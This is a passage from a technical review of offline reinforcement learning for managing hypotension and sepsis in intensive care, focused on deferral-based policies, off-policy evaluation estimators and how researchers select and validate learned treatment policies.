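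Requiring a minimum number of cases would not have ruled out this recommendation. Regions 17 and 18 had enough untreated patients to qualify, and by these rewards those patients did no worse than the others. Decision Points RL would accept "none" there on the same grounds if it used a similar reward. People caught the recommendation by reading a short list. Sharma and colleagues publish no such list for Decision Points RL, whose policy exists only as a search through the stored records.

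### Why similar patients receive different treatments

Both methods learn only where doctors treated patients who look the same in the records differently, and their value depends on why the doctors did so. If the reason is habit, the records resemble a small trial. For example, if one doctor nearly always starts a vasopressor, another nearly always gives a bolus, and patients see whichever doctor is on shift, then the two groups of patients are alike and the difference in their outcomes is due to the treatment. But if the reason is something about the patient that was never recorded in the database, such as crackling sounds in the lungs, the groups differ before treatment.

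There is good evidence that habit partly explains why doctors' doses differ. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a physical simulation study, presented doctors with six patient scenarios and asked for their fluid and vasopressor doses. The doses varied widely even though every doctor had the same information about each patient. Some of the variation depended on the case. For example, doctors gave less fluid to a patient who had already had more.

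Anaesthetists vary too, according to *Inter-anesthesiologist Practice Variation in Vasopressor Administration for Intraoperative Hypotension*, which covers 900 planned operations and 2,146 episodes of low pressure. After adjustment for patient, drug and surgical characteristics, an anaesthetist's probability of treating an episode with a vasopressor ranged from about 4% to 52%. Low pressure during surgery is often a passing effect of the anaesthetic, so the range would probably be narrower for patients in shock.

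But hospital records seldom show which of the two reasons applied. Zhang and colleagues checked the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had acted differently from the learned policy. They found general plans, such as reducing the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for specific decisions. Researchers could in principle compare doctors with different habits, but this is difficult in MIMIC-IV because the staff identifiers do not reliably show who made a decision.

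Researchers can more easily check whether the regions of disagreement are real or a product of their own settings. Brown, Raval and colleagues, in *Where do doctors disagree?*, studied the simpler question of whether to give a vasopressor to hypotensive patients in MIMIC-III. They trained classifiers to predict the decision, clustered patients by the classifiers' internal representations, and repeated this with many different design choices. The overall layout of the regions stayed the same, and experts reviewed a summary of each region's characteristics.

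That result makes it less likely that regions like those of Zhang and colleagues are artifacts of a single clustering. It does not show which treatment is better in a region, and a stable region could equally be one where doctors consistently respond to the same unrecorded sign. To use such a region as evidence, a researcher would still need to find out how the treated patients differed from the untreated ones.

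### What deferral costs

The method gives no advice where records are sparse, as they are for unusual and very sick patients. Doctors have the least experience with these patients and might most want help with them. Where records are dense, doctors have seen many similar patients, so the method can improve on their decisions only if they share a habit that is worse than an available alternative, like that of the careless expert in the grid simulation. Such habits may well exist, since the wide variation in fluid doses suggests that some of the doses are wrong. But the null results of the trials suggest that many of the differences have little effect on survival.

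The calculation that deferring does not worsen outcomes also assumes that clinicians in deferred states act as they did in the records. Doctors who are used to the tool may act differently. After seeing three recommendations during a patient's stay, they might take the absence of one as a sign that the patient is doing well, when it only means that the records contain too few similar patients. Any hospital that used the method would need a display that distinguishes "no recommendation" from "recommend no treatment" to reduce this risk.

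Deferral partly answers an objection from Yan and colleagues, who argue that methods restricting only single actions fail to control where a series of treatments takes the patient. When a patient reaches a state with too few neighbours in the records, Decision Points RL defers to the doctor. By then, however, its earlier recommendations have helped to produce the condition the doctor has to treat. This problem is probably small at the settings Sharma and colleagues chose, because the method acts in few states, but it would grow with a lower threshold or a larger radius.

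*Policy Learning with Abstention*, presented at AISTATS in 2026, uses a different rule for deferring. Its method, which starts from single treatment decisions, first finds a set of policies that all appear close to the best, then abstains based on where they disagree. A count threshold does not account for how close the alternatives are. In the invented example with 400 cases, Decision Points RL recommended the vasopressor because its average return was 2.3, compared with 2.2 for the bolus. Near-optimal policies might well disagree about that patient, and the newer method could then leave the choice to the doctor.

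Its guarantee also improves faster with more data. The possible shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of cases, so ten times as many cases cut it to a tenth, whereas in the Decision Points theorem they cut the statistical part of the limit only to about a third. The basic version of this result requires knowing the true probability that each patient would receive each treatment, which a trial provides by design but hospital records don't. The version that estimates those probabilities still depends on the database containing the doctors' reasons for choosing treatments.

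## Estimating the value of a policy no patient has received

Sharma and colleagues estimated a higher value for Decision Points RL, a policy that nobody had followed, than for the clinicians. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) uses records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way to estimate the returns a different policy would have produced. Researchers can reweight the patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy, train a model to predict the returns, or combine the two. Most tests of these methods come from sepsis studies, which use the same drugs and database as the hypotension studies but usually four-hour time steps.

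### Reweighting the patients whose doctors agreed

Importance sampling gives every test patient a weight. At each step, researchers divide the probability that the new policy, π_e, would give the recorded treatment by the probability that clinicians, π_b, would give it. They then multiply these ratios over the whole stay:

w = Π [π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)]

With N test patients and a return G for each, the two standard estimates are:

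- **Importance sampling:** V = (1/N) × Σ wG
- **Weighted importance sampling (WIS):** V = Σ wG / Σ w

If the policy recommends exactly one treatment in each state, the numerator of each ratio is 1 when the doctor gave that treatment and 0 otherwise. A single disagreement between the policy and the doctor therefore sets the weight of the whole stay to zero.

In the earlier invented state, clinicians gave fluids to 62.5% of patients and a vasopressor to 37.5%. To estimate the value of always giving the vasopressor, we can use only the patients who received it, on average 15 out of 40 test patients. If by chance only 10 received it, with an average return of 2.4, each of them gets a weight of 1/0.375, or 2.67, and the other 30 get zero. Importance sampling then gives 10 × 2.67 × 2.4 / 40 = 1.6, which is too low only because fewer patients than expected received the vasopressor. Weighted importance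 sampling divides by the sum of the weights, 26.7, instead of by 40, and gives 2.4.

Plain importance sampling is correct on average over many test sets if researchers know the clinicians' probabilities of choosing each treatment, clinicians sometimes gave every treatment the policy recommends, and the records contain the reasons for their choices. But a single estimate can fall far outside the range of possible returns. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, scored sepsis patients at +100 for survival and −100 for death, and the plain estimates were many orders of magnitude outside that range. Weighted importance sampling is slightly biased in small samples, but its estimates always fall within the range of returns that real patients had.

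A per-decision version weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, so a disagreement at hour 30 no longer cancels the rewards from the first 29 hours. This helps when the reward is an hourly blood pressure score but makes no difference when the only reward is survival at the end of the stay.

### Why deferral makes evaluation possible

Patients in the Decision Points study have 58 hourly steps on average. If clinicians match a fixed policy with probability 0.8 at each step, the chance that they match it for all 58 steps is 0.8⁵⁸, or about 0.0000024. Among 1,000 test patients with 58 steps each, the expected number of full matches is 0.0024, and it would take more than 400,000 patients to expect one.

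Now suppose the policy defers at all but three steps, and clinicians match it with probability 0.5 at each of those three. In deferred states the policy does whatever the clinician does, so the ratio is 1 and those steps don't affect the weight. The chance of a full match is 0.5³, so about 125 patients count, each with a weight of 8. Clinicians agree with this policy less often per recommendation, but it makes far fewer recommendations.

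| Steps with a recommendation | Chance of a match at each | Patients matching, of 1,000 | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.8 | 0.0024 | 418,000 |
| 58 | 0.95 | 51 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 125 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 8 | 125 |

Deferral is not enough on its own. If clinicians chose each of the three recommended treatments only a fifth of the time, only about eight of 1,000 patients would have received all three. Requiring a minimum number of similar cases for each recommendation does not prevent this, because a treatment given to 50 of 1,000 similar patients could meet the minimum even though clinicians chose it only 5% of the time.

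The effective sample size, introduced earlier, follows from the weights:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For 125 patients who each have a weight of 8, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (125 × 64) = 125. The formula matters more when weights differ. If one patient has a weight of 400 and 100 others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only 1.6, because the estimate depends mostly on one patient's outcome.

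An effective sample of 125 is large for this field but too small to detect a difference like the one in ARISE FLUIDS, where death rates in the two arms differed by two percentage points. With a death rate near 15%, the margin of error is about six points either way. Narrowing it to one point would take about 4,900 effective patients, or 39,000 test patients if one in eight received treatment that matches the policy. That is more than half of all the intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, many of whom never have low blood pressure.

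Real policies that act at every step match far fewer patients. In the 2018 sepsis study, Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of 25 of 3,855 test patients matched the learned policy throughout. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167. The matching patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps against 13 for all patients, because a short stay has fewer chances for disagreement. An estimate based on them mostly describes people who left intensive care, or died, within a day.

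This selection can make withholding treatment look better than it is. With a weighted per-decision estimator, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to beat the clinicians and the learned policy. Only the stays of patients who never received either treatment kept any weight to the end, and most of those patients were less sick. Weighting should correct for this by giving more weight to untreated patients who looked sick, but it can't if there are almost none, or if the state description misses how sick they were.

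### Errors in the clinicians' probabilities

Researchers have to estimate π_b, and small errors multiply across steps. If a model puts the clinicians' probability 5% too low at every step, a three-step weight is about 17% too large and a 58-step weight is about 20 times too large. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that all patients share, but not one that varies between patients.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that in their sepsis data, the model of clinicians' choices tended to be most wrong about treatments with low predicted probabilities. Errors there do the most damage because low probabilities produce the largest weights. When the researchers tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often events happen, it pushed more probabilities towards 0 and 1 and made the largest weights even larger.

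The usual remedies limit the weights directly. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) mixes 5% uniformly random choice into its estimate of the clinicians' policy, so no treatment has a probability near zero. Other researchers cap the ratio at each step. Both methods make the estimate steadier but slightly change what it measures, and the more ratios the cap changes, the less the result reflects the original policy.

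### Predicting returns with fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) needs no weights and no estimate of the clinicians' probabilities. It learns the Q-values of the new policy in rounds:

1. Set Q(s, a) to zero for every state and action.
2. For each recorded step, compute a target, r + γ × Q(s′, π_e(s′)), where π_e(s′) is the treatment that the policy would choose in the next state.
3. Fit a new Q to these targets, with a neural network, a linear formula or an average over similar cases.
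4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.
5. Average Q(s₀, π_e(s₀)) over the patients' first states.

This method is Q-learning without the maximum, so the evaluation itself does not favor actions whose average outcomes were high by chance. It also uses every recorded step, including those from patients whose later treatment differed from the policy's choices, so its estimates vary much less than those from importance sampling.

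The weakness is the extrapolation error described earlier. If clinicians almost never gave π_e(s′) to patients like these, the target in step 2 depends on the model's guess. A neural network would still return an estimate, with no sign of the problem. In their hypotension study, Gottesman and colleagues instead averaged over similar cases, which makes such gaps visible. If an influential step leads to a state where no similar patient received the policy's next treatment, they conclude that the records cannot evaluate the policy.

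Some studies skip the evaluation step and report the Q-values that the learning algorithm produced, which still contain Q-learning's overestimates. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which covers stroke treatment in a registry of 129,000 patients, compared these values with estimates from fitted Q evaluation (FQE) on about 450 training runs. The learned Q-values were between 5 and 131 times larger. The effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21% of patients, so FQE was the least problematic choice.

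Neither type of estimate measures whether a policy makes medical sense. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* notes that FQE cannot detect whether a policy follows clinical principles. The paper proposes an audit that makes controlled changes to a patient's measurements and checks the policy's response against the sepsis guidelines. For a hypotension policy, the obvious test is to lower the MAP, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the policy raises the vasopressor dose. This test needs no outcome data, so the size of the matched sample doesn't limit it.

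### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses weighted patients to correct it. For a single decision:

V = (1/N) × Σ [V̂(s) + w × (G − Q̂(s, a))]

V̂(s) is the predicted return under the new policy, and Q̂(s, a) is the predicted return for the treatment the patient received. In the example of the 40 test patients, a model might predict a return of 3.0 for the vasopressor. The 10 patients who received it averaged 2.4, so the predictions for them would be 0.6 too high on average. The correction is 10 × 2.67 × (−0.6) / 40 = −0.4, which lowers the estimate from 3.0 to 2.6. If the expected 15 patients had received the drug, the correction would have been −0.6, giving the correct estimate of 2.4.

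For a whole stay, the same correction applies at every step:

V = (1/N) × Σ over patients Σ over steps γᵗ × [w₀:ₜ × (rₜ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)) + w₀:ₜ₋₁ × V̂(sₜ)]

Here w₀:ₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t, and the weight before the first step is 1. A weighted version divides by the sum of the weights at each step.

The estimator is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the clinicians' probabilities or the predicted returns are right. A good model also reduces the noise by shrinking the differences that the large weights multiply. But there is no such guarantee when both parts are wrong, which is the normal situation in intensive care. When almost no patients' treatment matches the policy beyond the first few steps, there is also little data for the correction, and the estimate for the rest of the stay is either close to the model's guess or heavily dependent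 on a few huge weights. Luo and colleagues found that the doubly robust estimates were well above or well below the importance sampling ones depending on the reward, and concluded that errors in both parts make the estimator doubly fragile.

### The dose-difference curve

In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment policy learned from intensive-care records, in *Nature Medicine*. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), it clustered patients by 48 variables and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose every four hours. Off-policy evaluation estimated a higher value for the policy than for the clinicians' decisions, and patients died least often when their doses were close to the recommended ones.

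Researchers usually plot that last finding with the difference between the given and recommended doses on the horizontal axis and the death rate on the vertical axis. The curve is U-shaped and lowest where the difference is zero, which seems to show that doctors should have followed the policy.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that a vasopressor has no effect on survival and that doctors give more of it to sicker patients, so mortality is 10% among patients given none, 20% among those on a low dose and 45% among those on a high dose. For a policy that never treats anyone, the dose difference equals the dose each patient received, so mortality is lowest at a difference of zero and rises as the difference grows. The policy looks beneficial even though the drug has no effect, because of confounding by indication.

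In 2018 Gottesman and colleagues drew these curves using real sepsis patients for their learned policy, a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated. All three curves had the U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. The dose categories explain why the random policy did so well. Researchers split the non-zero doses into four groups of equal size, but most doses are small and a few are very large. On a scale long enough for the large doses, the middle of every group except the top one is close to zero, so a recommendation below the top category looks almost the same as no treatment.

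The same study suggests that researchers cannot use the curve to identify one good policy. When the researchers grouped patients into 100 clusters and repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatments. They advised against such curves and recommended review by expert clinicians instead. Their paper, which criticised earlier work, appeared some months before the AI Clinician paper, and Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote both.

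### Random doses that beat the doctors

Luo and colleagues ran the largest check of these methods on sepsis data. They scored ten policies with nine measures on 13 groups of patients from MIMIC-III, under three rewards and with five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluation runs. Five of the ten policies were deliberately crude, including one that chose doses at random, one that never treated and one that always gave the maximum dose. A good evaluation method should never rank these above trained doctors.

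The table shows some of the results for the whole test set under a reward based on NEWS2, a score that hospital staff use to spot deteriorating patients. A higher reward is better, and the maximum is zero.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No treatment | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
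| Deep Q-network (no safeguard for rare actions) | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

The clinicians' observed return was −4.39. Weighted importance sampling ranks random dosing above the clinicians, the imitation policy and both safeguarded learning methods. The doubly robust estimates rank giving everyone the maximum dose second, behind only the unprotected Q-network. Taken at face value, they also put every policy far above the clinicians, including the one that treats no one.

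In the importance sampling column, the no-treatment policy, batch-constrained Q-learning and a crude policy that alternates between doses all received exactly the same score, −4.58, probably because the same very few patients held nearly all the weight each time.

Luo and colleagues see some promise in particular groups of patients. Among patients whose NEWS2 score fell quickly but erratically, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 by weighted importance sampling, against −3.41 for the clinicians, and it beat imitation on most measures. The benefit might be real, but with so many groups and measures some wins will occur by luck, and random dosing also beat the clinicians in this group, at −3.14. Luo and colleagues recommend that every study include crude policies and an imitation policy. This takes almost no extra work and would expose many unreliable estimates before publication.

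### Estimators that disagree

A more recent result shows how large the disagreement can be even for a policy whose value nobody needs to estimate. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, scored a learned policy and the clinicians on one test set:

| Estimator | Learned policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 |
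| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 |

All three estimators give the learned policy a higher value than the clinicians' policy, by between 0.30 and 0.66. But researchers can calculate the clinicians' value by averaging the returns in the records, and two of the estimators differ on it by about nine points. Unless those two use different scales for returns, at least one has an error more than ten times as large as the improvement it estimates.

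Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, found that estimators of a policy's value disagreed even in sign. They trained a language model to imitate clinicians' doses for sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. At each four-hour step, the model proposes eight treatments and a separate value model picks one. They restricted the language model's output to 25 dose combinations so that they could compute the exact probability of each. Importance weights require these probabilities, which free text does not provide.

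The policies were tested on 500 held-out patients, 15.2% of whom had died. Survival scored 1 and death −1, discounted over the stay, so a policy's true value must lie between −1 and 1.

| Policy | Doubly robust (95% interval) | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (estimated) | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 |
| Random doses | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 |
| Neural version of the AI Clinician's approach | −0.517 (−0.695 to 1.105) | 0.646 |
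| Language model imitating clinicians | −0.108 (−0.367 to 1.411) | 0.583 |
| The same model with value-based selection | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 |

For random dosing, the doubly robust estimate is worse than if every patient had died, while the FQE estimate is moderately good. The imitation policy is the clearest test because it copies the clinicians, so its value should be close to theirs. The FQE estimate is close, but the doubly robust estimate is 0.775 lower and is clearly wrong here. FQE isn't reliable either. Its estimate for the neural policy is higher than for the clinicians, and this is the kind of policy for which it has the least data to base predictions on. Its intervals are also very narrow, about ±0.016 for random dosing, because they leave out any error in the fitted model.

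Pei and colleagues sensibly treat agreement between the two estimators as stronger evidence than either alone, and only the policy with value-based selection scored higher than the clinicians on both. But some of that agreement is built in, because both estimators use predictions from the same fitted models. Even for the policy with value-based selection, limiting the ratios to between 1/20 and 20 changed nearly half of them. For a policy that simply took the treatment the value model rated highest, it changed 92%.

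The size of the gain is another reason for caution. If stays did not change in length, raising the value from 0.667 to 0.881 would cut deaths from about 15% to about 4%. Pei and colleagues say their values are not estimates of mortality change, and it is hard to believe that dosing alone could cut deaths this much when differences in large trials are one or two percentage points. On 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, the estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172.

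Larger test sets help with only part of the problem. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used weighted importance sampling on 6,928 held-out patients from MIMIC-IV and calculated a confidence interval from 10,000 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the same patients. The interval shows how much the result depends on which patients were in the test set, but it doesn't reflect errors in the estimated probabilities of the clinicians' treatment choices, because those errors are the same in every redraw.

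### Checking whether the weights do their job

Researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, routinely test their weights for covariate balance before looking at any outcome. After weighting, patients who received different treatments should look alike in everything measured before treatment.

Suppose 80 of 100 patients with high lactate received a vasopressor, as did 20 of 100 patients with normal lactate. The treated group is then 80% high-lactate and the untreated group 20%. If the estimated treatment probabilities are correct, weighting counts each treated high-lactate patient 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each treated normal-lactate patient 1/0.2 = 5 times. Each kind then adds up to 100 in the treated group, and the same happens in the untreated group. If a model wrongly gave everyone a probability of 0.5, the treated group would still be 80% high-lactate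 after weighting, and comparing the weighted groups would reveal the error.

Spear, Pope and Sebire, in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the sepsis task that the AI Clinician made standard, with 25 treatments and up to 18 four-hour steps. They compared groups of patients who had received different sequences of treatment and tested whether the weighted groups differed by less than a quarter of a standardised unit. They could not establish balance. They conclude that either the models of clinicians' choices are wrong or miss causes, or the check is too noisy for long stays. In both cases, they argue, existing studies are not statistically robust.

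The check is noisy because 25 treatments allow 390,625 possible sequences after four steps, so most groups are tiny. The variances of the groups had already diverged by then. A failure for this reason doesn't prove bias, but it leaves the weights unverified. A policy that acts at three steps would need far fewer comparisons, so the check should be more informative for Decision Points RL than for the policies Spear and colleagues examined.

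Spear and colleagues also present balance as a test for hidden causes, which seems too strong. Treatment probabilities that are correct given the recorded features will balance those features even if doctors also acted on something unrecorded, so the test could miss a hidden cause.

### Showing clinicians the records that matter most

Statistics cannot tell whether a strange record is a mistake, but a doctor often can. For their hypotension cohort, Gottesman and colleagues developed influence analysis, which finds the records that move an estimate most. The influence of a record is the change in the policy's estimated value when researchers remove that record. For weighted importance sampling, where a record is a whole stay, it has a simple form:

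influence = [w / (W − w)] × (V − G)

W is the sum of all the weights. If a patient holds 10% of W and has a return of 0.5, while the overall estimate is 2.0, removing that patient raises the estimate by 0.111 × 1.5 = 0.17, or about 8%. For fitted Q-evaluation, removing one step also changes the values of earlier states that lead to it. The researchers derived exact formulas so they did not have to refit the model thousands of times.

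They flag every record that moves the estimate by more than 5%, and what happens next depends on what they find:

- If there are none, the estimate is at least stable.
- If a flagged step leads to a state where no similar patient received the policy's treatment, the records can't evaluate the policy.
- Otherwise, a clinician looks at each flagged record with the hours around it and judges whether it is typical. The researchers can then correct it, remove it or declare the estimate unreliable.

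In a cancer simulator, where the policy's true value was known, the flags reflected how accurate the estimate was. With plenty of data, there were no flags and the error was below 1%. With less data, the analysis found a dead end and the error was 38%. When a few patients responded very differently from the rest, the error was 23%, and the flagged records belonged to those patients.

The hypotension test used 346 stays with 6,863 steps. The policy was deliberately modest and recommended whatever clinicians had most often done for the 50 most similar patients. Six steps each still moved the estimate by more than 5%, including the false blood pressure reading and the mistimed fluid treatments described earlier. Because a single reading out of thousands could shift the policy's estimated value by almost a third, a reported gain of a few percent is hard to trust unless the study has checked for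 such influential steps.

One limit of this method is that a single specialist reviewed the records, and others might judge them differently. A record's influence also depends on both the data and the estimator, and in the cancer simulator three importance sampling methods flagged different patients. Two similar faulty records can each appear to have little influence, because removing one leaves the other in place. An error spread thinly over many patients, such as pairing states with the wrong hour's treatment, would not show up as a single influential record.

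### Simulated patients

A simulator avoids both weights and matching. Researchers learn from the records how patients change after each treatment, start simulated patients from real first states, and let the policy choose their treatments, as many times as they like. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the learned model, whose errors accumulate. If a simulator overstates the effect of a treatment by 1 mmHg an hour, the simulated pressure is 10 mmHg too high after ten hours, which is enough to make a patient in shock appear to have an acceptable MAP.

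Such models tend to be too optimistic. In the 2018 sepsis study, the clinicians' policy had a value of about 30 on the scale from −100 to 100. Gottesman and colleagues calculated that a value of 50 would mean that no patient died. Their model gave the learned policy about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

Comparisons between simulated results need a common simulator. *ClinSDT* (2026), a sepsis study on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, scores each method's policy by the fall in SAPS-II, a severity score, that the method's own learned forecaster predicts. The new method came first in all four overall comparisons. On MIMIC-III it scored 1.36 over five steps and 8.75 over ten, against 0.57 and 2.94 for the best competitor. The study states that the scores are not on a shared scale, so a method with a more optimistic forecaster could score higher without treating patients better.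 Accumulating error may also explain part of the more than sixfold rise in the new method's score when the simulated period doubled.

*Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) evaluated its sepsis policies by running them on simulated patients from held-out starting states. Random dosing scored clearly worst, at −8.27, so this simulator at least passed the test that weighted importance sampling failed for Luo and colleagues. However, the discount factor of 0.7 per step reduces the weight of a reward ten steps away to under 3%, so the comparison mostly reflects short-term effects.

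For hypotension, Health Gym, released by Kuo and colleagues, provides a fixed set of synthetic stays. Researchers can use them to practise methods without access to real patients, but the records don't respond if a policy chooses a different dose, so they are not a simulator in this sense. MedGym, the benchmark in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning*, does respond. It lets researchers vary whether a policy acts at fixed or flexible times, how much patients differ from one another, and whether the score includes safety during the stay as well as the final result. Conclusions about which policies were better changed materially with these choices. Because researchers can run a policy in a simulator and see its true score there, simulators may be more useful for finding out when OPE methods fail than for showing that a policy would help a patient.

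## Choosing a method's settings on held-out patients

Every learning method has settings, called hyperparameters, that researchers fix before learning starts. Decision Points RL needs a minimum number of similar cases, N∧, and a radius r within which a past case counts as similar. Conservative Q-learning needs a penalty weight, α. Methods that use a neural network also need a network size, a learning rate and a length of training. Different settings produce different policies from the same records, and researchers have to choose a policy without trying any on a patient.

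### How much the settings matter

Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, measured the effect of an algorithm's settings in a sepsis simulator, where they could run each learned policy to find its true score. One algorithm produced policies with average scores from about −12 to −3, depending on its settings. The best policy in that simulator scored about 8.

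Good settings for one task can be poor for another. When Sharma and colleagues tuned CQL on five Atari games, the best α was 0.0001 in one game, 0.01 in two and 0.1 in the other two. They could find these values because a game can be replayed. They trained with each value, played the game 20 times and kept the best. The equivalent in a hospital would be to treat a separate group of patients in shock under each setting and see which group did best.

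Settings are harder to choose for a treatment policy than for a model that only makes predictions. Researchers can compare a predicted risk of death with what happened to held-out patients. But if a policy recommends a vasopressor for a patient who received a fluid bolus, the records don't show what would have happened with the vasopressor. Tang and Wiens (2021) report in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that most health studies had therefore used default settings, which may not give the best policy and makes comparisons between methods unfair.

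### Three groups of patients

The alternative is to let an off-policy estimate stand in for the missing trial:

1. Divide the patients at random into training, validation and test groups.
2. Learn one policy from the training patients for each combination of settings.
3. Estimate the value of each policy on the validation patients, using an estimator chosen in advance.
4. Keep the policy with the highest estimate and freeze everything, including the features, the reward and the estimator.
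5. Estimate the value of that policy once on the test patients, and report the result whatever it is.

Researchers need to divide the data by patient, not by hour. If hours from one stay fell into both the training and validation groups, the nearest neighbours of a validation hour would often be the same patient's hours just before and after it, with almost the same return. Decision Points RL would then appear to perform much better than it would on new patients. Patients who return to intensive care cause a milder form of the problem. Intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV average about 1.4 stays each, so all of a person's stays belong in one group. Researchers should also use only the training patients to compute any number from the data, such as the median that replaces a missing lactate or the cut-offs that divide vasopressor doses into thirds.

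The estimators rely on fitted models. Tang and Wiens fitted these models on the validation patients and then scored the policies on the same patients. They acknowledge that this may violate an independence assumption behind the estimators, but using a separate group for fitting would have left fewer patients for both fitting and scoring.

### What the Decision Points study reports

Sharma and colleagues had all three groups. They chose a threshold of 50 from the options 10, 30 and 50, and a radius of 10. They do not say which other radii they tried, which score they used to compare settings, or whether they computed it on the validation patients or on the 1,000 patients in the final evaluation. If they used the validation patients, as having that group suggests, the final estimate is free of selection bias. Otherwise, it is probably too high.

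The chosen threshold, 50, is the highest of the three values tried, so the best one may be higher. Sharma and colleagues may have chosen 50 for its caution rather than its score, which would be sensible, but they don't explain the choice.

Some of the lead that Decision Points RL had over SPIBB, PQI and CQL may come from differences in tuning. SPIBB and PQI received the sets of treatments that N∧ and r had produced for Decision Points RL, so nobody tuned them for their own performance. For CQL, the paper lists the penalties tried in the simulations but none for the hypotension patients.

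### Why the winning score is too high

Picking the policy with the best score carries the same risk as picking the treatment with the best average, because the winner is probably the one whose error was most favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. By their figures, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), the highest of three independent estimates of equally good options exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard errors on average, and the highest of ten exceeds it by 1.54.

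In a hypothetical case, each policy makes three recommendations per patient, like the earlier one, and one patient in eight counts towards its estimate. With 500 validation patients and a death rate of 15%, the standard error of each estimate is about 4.5 percentage points. The last row extends the calculation to 96 policies.

| Equally good policies compared | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In percentage points of survival |
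|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 |
| 96 | 2.49 | 11.2 |

If none of ten candidate policies saved any lives, the one that scored best would still appear to cut deaths from 15% to about 8%. By comparison, the two arms of the ARISE FLUIDS trial differed by two percentage points.

The true bias is usually smaller than this. The candidates share the same validation patients, and policies with thresholds of 30 and 50 make many of the same recommendations, so their estimates tend to err in the same direction. If every pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the bias for three policies would fall from 3.8 points to 1.7. The bias also shrinks when some candidates are truly better than others.

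Candidates that depart further from usual care have noisier estimates, however, so luck can raise their scores more. Suppose one policy has a threshold of 10 and a standard error of 6 points, a second has a threshold of 50 and a standard error of 2, and both are exactly as good as the clinicians. If the errors are independent, each policy scores higher than the other half the time. The higher score is too high by an average of 4.5 points when it belongs to the first policy and 0.5 points when it belongs to the second. Researchers can protect against this by dropping candidates with a small effective sample size before comparing scores, as Futoma and colleagues did with their minimum of 50.

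A test group removes the selection bias because its patients played no part in the choice. Any luck that helped a policy score best on the validation patients doesn't carry over, so on average the test score is what the estimator would give without any selection. This works only if the test group is used once. If researchers see a disappointing test result, change the radius and try again, they are choosing the better of two scores on the test patients, and the bias returns.

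### Errors that all three groups share

A random split of one hospital's records leaves the same systematic errors in the training, validation and test groups. Suppose policy A has a true survival rate of 85%, and its estimated rate is also 85%. Policy B has a true rate of 83%, but it recommends a vasopressor mostly in states where doctors gave the drug to patients with strong hearts. The database does not record heart function, so the estimate for B is 88%. B therefore scores higher on the validation patients, and its estimate on the test patients is also 88%. A larger test group would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

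Comparing more policies makes this worse, since it raises the chance that one of them scores well because of an unrecorded cause, and the selection step will favour that policy. Preprocessing errors also affect the test group, such as code that pairs each state with the wrong hour's treatment or a cohort filter that leaves out patients who responded quickly.

Finding such errors requires data that differ from the training data in the relevant way. The easiest option within MIMIC-IV is to learn from earlier years and test on later ones, using the three-year labels. This would show whether a policy still works when clinical practice changes, but it would not reveal a cause that the hospital never recorded.

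### Which estimator picks the best policy

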